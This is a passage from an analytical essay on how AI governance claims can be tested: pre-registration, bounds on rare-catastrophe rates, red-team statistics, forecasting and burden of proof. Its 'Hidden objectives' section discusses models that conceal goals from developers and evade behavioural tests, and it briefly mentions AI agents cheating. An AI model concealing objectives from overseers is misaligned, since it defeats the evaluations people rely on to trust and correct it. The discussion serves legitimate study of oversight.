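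Vague or ignored plans are the most serious practical problem, as the economics trials show. Reviewers can compare each paper with its plan and list the differences. Researchers can also publish every result the plan promised in a short report, separate from the article that interprets them.

Registration protects against choosing an analysis because of its result, but it can't fix an analysis that relied on a poor comparison from the start. If the economists who studied restaurant grades in Los Angeles had registered their model in 1997, they would still have mistaken the end of a salmonella outbreak for the effect of the grades.

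### How far AI policy research uses the practice

AI research has only partly adopted pre-registration. *Reproducibility* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports that the field's publication venues do not require it. NeurIPS hosted workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions. Some researchers have pre-registered experiments, including Vaid's on cheating among AI agents and Altay and Gilardi's on content labels. Pre-registration seems to be much rarer in studies of actual laws, where researchers make more choices and readers have more reason to worry about those choices.

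Pre-registration is easier to abuse in experiments on AI agents than in trials with human volunteers. A researcher could run an AI experiment in secret, register it and run it again in an afternoon, whereas a single trial with volunteers takes months. The registration is more convincing if someone else runs the final version, or if the registration specifies a model that the developer has not yet released.

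Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI venues to make pre-registration compulsory, arguing that unreliable research leaves policymakers dependent on what companies tell them. Most of their evidence comes from other sciences. When 100 psychology studies were repeated, only 36% produced a significant result in the same direction as the original. One reason for caution, from Brodeur and colleagues, is that plans may be associated with better research now because the people who write them want to be held to them, and a requirement could fill the registries with vague plans. A requirement would probably work better if it specified what a plan must contain, including one main outcome, the smallest effect of interest and a decision rule, and if somebody checked the plan before the study began.

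## Claims that no available data can test, and how to decide without a test

Some claims about AI governance cannot be tested with the data available before a decision is due. The outcome may be too rare to count, or no available test may detect it. The claim may concern an event that could happen only once, or it may be a value judgement. Legislators still have to vote for or against rules that depend on such claims.

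### Rare catastrophes

Suppose an AI catastrophe has the same chance, p, of happening in any year. The chance of n years in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. A record of n clean years rules out, at the 95% level, any p that would make such a record less than 5% likely. The highest annual chance still possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten years this is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. When n is large, the result is close to 3/n, which doctors call the rule of three. The same formula works for repeated tests of a model. The last three rows of the table use figures from *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems.

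| Clean years or tests | Highest chance per year or test still possible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

These figures are upper limits, so someone who put the annual chance at 1% for other reasons need not raise it to 26%. The formula also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year, so ten years without an event while models were weak are poor evidence about the next ten with stronger models.

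Showing that a rule reduces the chance takes far longer. Suppose the chance is 1% a year without the rule and 0.5% with it. The sample-size formula for trials, with years in place of people, gives

n = 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995)/0.005²

or about 4,700 years of observation with the rule and as many without it. Pooling 50 countries would cut this to about 93 years if each country were a separate test. They aren't, because people everywhere use the same few models and a pandemic crosses borders.

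A single catastrophe wouldn't settle whether a law works either. Suppose someone gives even odds that a new law has cut the annual chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Ten years without a catastrophe should raise her probability that it worked from 50% to 51%, while a catastrophe in the first year should lower it to 33%.

### What a clean test result can show

Repeating a test on a model is much quicker than waiting for another year of data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a test that finds no harmful answers should change someone's mind. It compares two possible rates of harmful answers per prompt, p and p/2. If n prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]^n. The table uses n = 520, the number of prompts in AdvBench, a public test set.

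| Rates compared | Odds of the higher rate after 520 clean prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | Fall to 7% of what they were |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | Fall to 77% |
| 0.001% and 0.0005% | Hardly change |

The test therefore provides strong evidence about common harms but almost none about very rare ones. 100,000 clean prompts would not halve the odds of a rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a chatbot that received ten million such prompts a day would give 100 harmful answers a day.

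Improving a test helps more than lengthening it. Kaur considers a testing method that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the method fails once against a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of what they were. If an unsafe model would answer 0.1% of ordinary prompts harmfully, it would take about 4,400 harmless answers to lower the odds as much. But nobody knows a method's success rates until researchers have tried it on models already known to be safe or unsafe.

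### Hidden objectives

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues while concealing it from its developers. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) explain why behavioural tests can't rule one out in their position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. A model that conceals its objective in every test leaves the same record as a model with nothing to hide, so passing more tests doesn't change the odds between the two.

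They examined 21 laws and other governance documents, seven of them closely. Each of the seven relies on at least one safety claim that outside testers could not check with the access they usually get. They gave California's SB 53 the worst of their three ratings because they think checking its claims about catastrophic abilities would require examining a model's internal workings.

This overstates SB 53, which requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risk, not to prove that a model has no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 texts directly. They accept that a company can comply with a law through its own documents, and their criticism applies mainly to officials and journalists who treat compliance as proof of safety.

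The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu is that no field of engineering proves the absence of danger. Regulators of aircraft and medical devices accept limits on how likely a failure is, and AI regulators could do the same. A model might also conceal its objective imperfectly. If a model with a hidden objective would reveal it in 5% of tests, the chance of 60 clean tests would be 0.95^60, or about 5%, so 60 clean results would be good evidence against such an objective. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, while nobody has comparable knowledge of advanced AI.

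Researchers can measure how well models conceal things by training one to have a hidden objective and asking auditors to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe one such exercise, in which teams with tools for examining the model's internal calculations did better than a team without access to its data. The result supports the reply for objectives like the planted one. Nobody knows whether an objective that arose by accident would be easier or harder to find.

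Looking inside a model doesn't give certainty either. One cited method caught at least 95% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 100 of every 100,000 answers were deceptive, it would flag at least 95 of them along with 999 honest answers, so over 90% of its warnings would be false.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their view if, within two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone. That's a useful commitment, but a count of caught objectives leaves out the ones everybody missed.

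### A pause that never happened

In March 2023 an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI developers to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months, but they did not stop. No available data can test the claim that a pause would have lowered the risk of catastrophe, because there is no world with a pause to compare with ours. Waiting until 2040 would not settle the claim either, since the absence of a catastrophe by then could be luck, and a six-month pause might only have delayed one that did happen.

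People can still find out where they disagree. Suppose both sides put the risk without a pause at 5%. They agree that a pause would lower it to 4% if every leading developer complied, but raise it to 7% if a careless developer carried on and took the lead. If the chance of full compliance is c, the risk with a pause is 4c + 7(1 − c) percent, which is below 5% only when c is above two-thirds.

The two sides could then investigate compliance, for example by testing whether inspectors can detect a secret training run. The figures of 4%, 5% and 7% would still be judgements, and anyone who rejected them would need a different calculation.

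### Finding the factual part of a value judgement

A person might say, "Courts should not use algorithms to set bail, because it is unfair." A good way to find the factual part of this statement is to ask her whether she would change her mind if the facts were different. She may believe that algorithms make more mistakes about Black defendants than about white ones. If a large study finding no such gap would make her drop her objection, the objection is factual. If she would still object because she thinks every defendant deserves to have a person decide, her objection is a value judgement, and no error rate could refute it.

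Data can still show the drawbacks of acting on a value. For example, someone might believe that judges should decide alone. If that made defendants wait two days longer for a hearing, she might keep her view, but she would also have to defend the delay.

### Partial tests

When nobody can test a whole claim, researchers can often test something connected to it.

One approach is to test necessary conditions. If an AI agent must complete four steps to do something dangerous and can't do one of them, it can't do the whole task. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out what failures at separate steps prove about the whole task. In one example, an agent has failed all ten attempts at each of four steps. If any failure sends it back to the start, these results show that its chance of finishing within 185 attempts at individual steps is at most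 1%. If it keeps its progress after a failure, they show this for only 10 attempts.

The method fails if the testers didn't list every route to the goal, or if the agent does better in real use than in the test. The test results can't reveal either problem.

**Near misses and precursor events** are more common than disasters, so people can count them. A fall from 100 near misses a year to 50 would be too large to attribute to chance. Near misses can also reveal dangers that a record of success hides. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues name this record among the reasons that engineers neglected safety warnings. But nine successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%. Engineers had found damage to the booster seals after several earlier shuttle flights, and the failure of one such seal caused the disaster.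 Managers had taken each safe return as a sign that the damage was acceptable.

Counting near misses is misleading when small and large accidents have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel found that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for a sign that its industrial processes were safe. Similarly, a fall in the number of rude chatbot answers would be no evidence about sabotage by AI agents.

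**Intermediate outcomes**, such as the links in the disclosure chain, lie between a rule and the harm it is meant to prevent. They can mislead, as an example from medicine shows. Doctors used to give heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predict death. A trial published in 1991 found that 63 of 755 patients who took one of two such drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo. An AI rule could similarly lead developers to fix more flaws while drawing their engineers away from a more dangerous problem.

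**Historical analogies** show what has happened with other technologies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the example of the Morris worm, a program that in 1988 infected 5–10% of all computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had warned about the weaknesses for years, and many of the weaknesses remained long afterwards because the early design was hard to change. The report concludes from this that governments should act while a technology is young.

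An analogy can support almost any conclusion, depending on which case people choose. The report's main cases are the internet, tobacco and fossil fuels, and its shorter ones are pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. None of the six is an example of a rule that proved unnecessary. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu epidemic that never came, and the vaccine was linked to hundreds of cases of a nerve disorder. Someone who started with that case would draw a different lesson about acting early.

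Simulation lets researchers try many rules with little effort. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) started with 31 possible measures against political manipulation, which can be combined in more than two billion ways. A search program chose combinations, and a language model rewrote short stories about AI harms as if each combination were in force. An AI rating, matched to the opinions of ordinary people, then estimated how much less severe the harm had become.

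Barnett and colleagues state that their simulation measures perceived harm reduction, not actual harm reduction. A policy works in the simulation if the language model writes a story in which it works. Such a simulation can suggest which policies deserve a trial, but it can't replace the trial.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasters can put a number on almost any future event, and the outcome later shows how good the number was. The usual measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. For N forecasts it is

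B = [(p₁ − o₁)² + (p₂ − o₂)² + … + (p_N − o_N)²]/N

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The example below is invented.

| Question | Forecast | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the state pass a label law this year? | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| Will a court block it? | 70% | No | 0.49 |
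| Will the governor resign? | 20% | No | 0.04 |

The average is 0.54/3, or 0.18, slightly better than always answering 50%. The score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has a 70% chance, she expects a score of 0.21 if she says so, but a worse score of 0.25 if she exaggerates to 90%.

Forecasts about AI have been wrong in both directions. Before the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues had results, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people what share of novices with AI would complete the three core tasks. The median forecast was 27%, and the result was 5.2%. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, gave a median of 16%, while virologists gave 40%. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's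 o3 model had done so by April 2025.

Forecasting scores are of little use for rare catastrophes. Suppose one person puts the annual chance of a disaster at 0.3% and another at 3%. In a year without a disaster, both get almost perfect scores, and the first does better by 0.0009. In a year with one, the second does better by 0.053, which cancels the lead the first would build over about 60 years without a disaster.

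One way to choose between forecasts of rare events is to score people on frequent events and trust those who do best, which assumes that skill at predicting frequent events carries over to rare ones. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts of the probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the middle half ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The people who had best predicted the laboratory trial gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone, but they also disagreed widely with each other.

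### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Legislators mostly want to know how much a rule would change the risk. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters about this in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. These figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

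The experts therefore expected these safeguards to lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, but nobody can ever score that number. If governments adopt the safeguards, there will be no outcome to compare with the 1.25% forecast, which assumes they don't. If governments don't adopt them, there will be no outcome to compare with the 0.4% forecast. If AI never gives so many people this ability, scorers have to discard both forecasts.

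A forecast can also be accurate and still misrepresent a policy's effect. Suppose a forecaster expects legislators to act only after a frightening near miss. She thinks a law would help, but because its passage would be a sign of danger, she might put the risk at 2% if they pass it and 1% if they don't. Question writers can reduce this problem by describing the same level of danger in both versions, as the study did. For measures that officials can assign by lottery, forecasters can predict the average result in each group, and researchers can score both predictions.

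### How much evidence to ask for

People who agree that most of this is uncertain still disagree about what governments should do meanwhile.

Rishi Bommasani and colleagues want AI policy to rest on credible evidence and to generate it. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani says policy can speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it doesn't stop governments from acting. He suggests more transparency from AI companies, outside testing before release, and legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith.

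This works well for a claim that is only untested, such as the effect of bias audits on hiring. For a rare catastrophe, more years of good evidence may leave the main question unanswered, and legislators would still have to choose. The word "credible" also needs a definition. Bommasani points out that health officials often want randomised trials, while economic officials accept forecasts.

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating delays the rules that would produce that evidence. They separate rules about what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from rules about how they do it, such as a duty to register models and report incidents. In food regulation, the equivalents are ingredient bans and required nutrition labels. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but consider it a reason to introduce reporting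 duties sooner. They largely agree with Bommasani and colleagues on these first steps.

They rely heavily on tobacco for their history of delay. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who later wrote that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The case shows that an industry can exploit such demands. But the US Surgeon General had concluded by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so the companies were disputing strong evidence. By contrast, independent scientists still disagree about the most severe AI risks. A fair test of Green's "always" would cover every occasion when people asked for more evidence, including those where the danger turned out to be small.

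Casper and colleagues also describe the cost of a registration duty as practically negligible. Researchers could check this by measuring the hours companies spend on registration, but they would also need to check whether the duty leads companies to run fewer tests.

### The argument over SB 1047

Opponents of California's SB 1047 argued for waiting. The *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from the technology trade association NetChoice and its allies, called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical" because nobody had used a model it covered to cause mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote in a letter published by the committee (2024) that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harm.

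This record was very weak evidence of safety. ChatGPT was less than two years old, and two years without a catastrophe are consistent with an annual chance of catastrophe of up to 78%. The argument also sets a standard that no successful safety rule could meet. The newsletter Transformer pointed out that ideally nobody will ever have evidence of such catastrophes, because they will never happen.

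Lofgren's letter makes a better argument that doesn't depend on the absence of disasters so far. She argued that the bill relied on standards and tests that did not yet exist, so a developer could not have known whether it was complying. That claim could be checked against the state of testing at the time. Her prediction that the bill would stop companies from releasing open models was about as hypothetical as the harms she dismissed. Her only example was Meta's decision to withhold some models from Europe. People who demand observed evidence of a rule's benefits should also demand it for the costs.

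Governor Newsom took a middle position in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024). He wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but that its rules must rest on evidence about where AI capabilities are heading. The expert group he then convened wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which counts theory and prediction as evidence, along with observed harm. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without seeing one explode.

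Physicists could predict that damage because they had measured the reactions involved. Nobody has an equally reliable theory of how a more capable model leads to a catastrophe. The report's evidence about trends is more useful, such as its figure that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists. Such results can show that a danger is getting closer, but not how likely it is.

### Who has to prove what

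When the evidence is weak, the side with the burden of proof usually loses. Suppose the legal limit on a model's failure rate is 0.1%, and a model passes all 1,000 of its tests. Its failure rate could still be anything up to about 0.3%, so the tests can't show whether it exceeds the limit. The model goes on sale if the government has to prove that it does, and stays off the market if the developer has to prove that it doesn't.

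The precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on people who promote a technology, as *Regulating AI* (2026) explains. Fewer dangerous products then reach the public, but more safe ones are kept from it. Choosing between these errors is a value judgement. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes statistical certificates for AI systems, acknowledges that its cautious method could lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough, and that there is always some chance a certified model is worse than its certificate states.

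Who can get the evidence is a factual question. Usually the developer can, because it has the model and the records. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues from aviation that the company using a system should have to show that the system's approval is still valid. But no company can prove that a model has no hidden objective. A law that required such proof would in effect ban the model, so legislators should debate it as a ban.

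A break-even calculation shows what someone has to believe to support a rule. If a rule costs $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule pays for itself when it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The experts' estimate of 0.85 points for biological safeguards would easily be enough if AI gave half of non-experts the ability the experts were asked about. A person who puts the whole annual chance at 0.005% should reject the rule on these figures, because even removing all of that risk would lower the chance by less than 0.1 points. The calculation doesn't show which of them is right, but supporting a cheap rule takes much less confidence than supporting an expensive one.

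People who disagree about the risk can sometimes agree on what would change their minds. Transformer recommends "if-then" commitments, under which a company or government decides in advance that if a model can do X, safeguard Y must be in place. Someone who thinks that no model will ever do X can accept this, since she expects the safeguard never to be required. The weak point is detecting X. Anthropic found that it could not always determine from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, so the commitment should also state what happens when the result is unclear.

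### Rules designed to be tested

Legislators can write a rule so that researchers will be able to tell whether it worked.

| Feature | What the law would say | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Staged start | Employers come under the rule in four groups, in an order drawn by lottery | Later groups change their conduct early |
| Pilot | A lottery picks half of the public agencies that volunteer, and the law names the result that would justify extending the scheme | Volunteers may be more careful than other agencies |
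| Review clause | The rule lapses on a fixed date unless legislators renew it after an independent evaluation of a named outcome | The date arrives before there are enough data |
| Data access | Covered and exempt companies keep the same records, starting a year before the rule, and approved researchers can use them | Companies record fewer incidents once someone is looking |

The review date should follow from a power calculation. Suppose that 5% of AI systems in public agencies cause a serious error each year, and that a rule is expected to cut this to 4%. A study needs about 6,700 systems in each group for 80% power. If 1,500 new systems enter each group every year and researchers follow each for a year, they need about four and a half years of new systems. A review with only two years of new systems would miss the effect more than half the time, and the legislature might let a useful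 rule lapse.

The law should also define the evidence before anyone collects it. The DO-178C standard already requires this of aircraft software developers, according to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, while AI companies often assemble their evidence after somebody questions their compliance. Seth and Sankarapu propose a similar approach to examining models' internals. An independent body would set minimum scores before the examination, and the examiner would publish the result even if the model failed.

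A lottery among a dozen developers would have too little statistical power to test rules on the most advanced models, so the review clause matters more for those rules. The clause should name outcomes that people can observe within a few years, such as the share of planted flaws that auditors find and the time developers take to fix them. It should not require evaluators to determine whether the law had halved a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, because that would take thousands of years.
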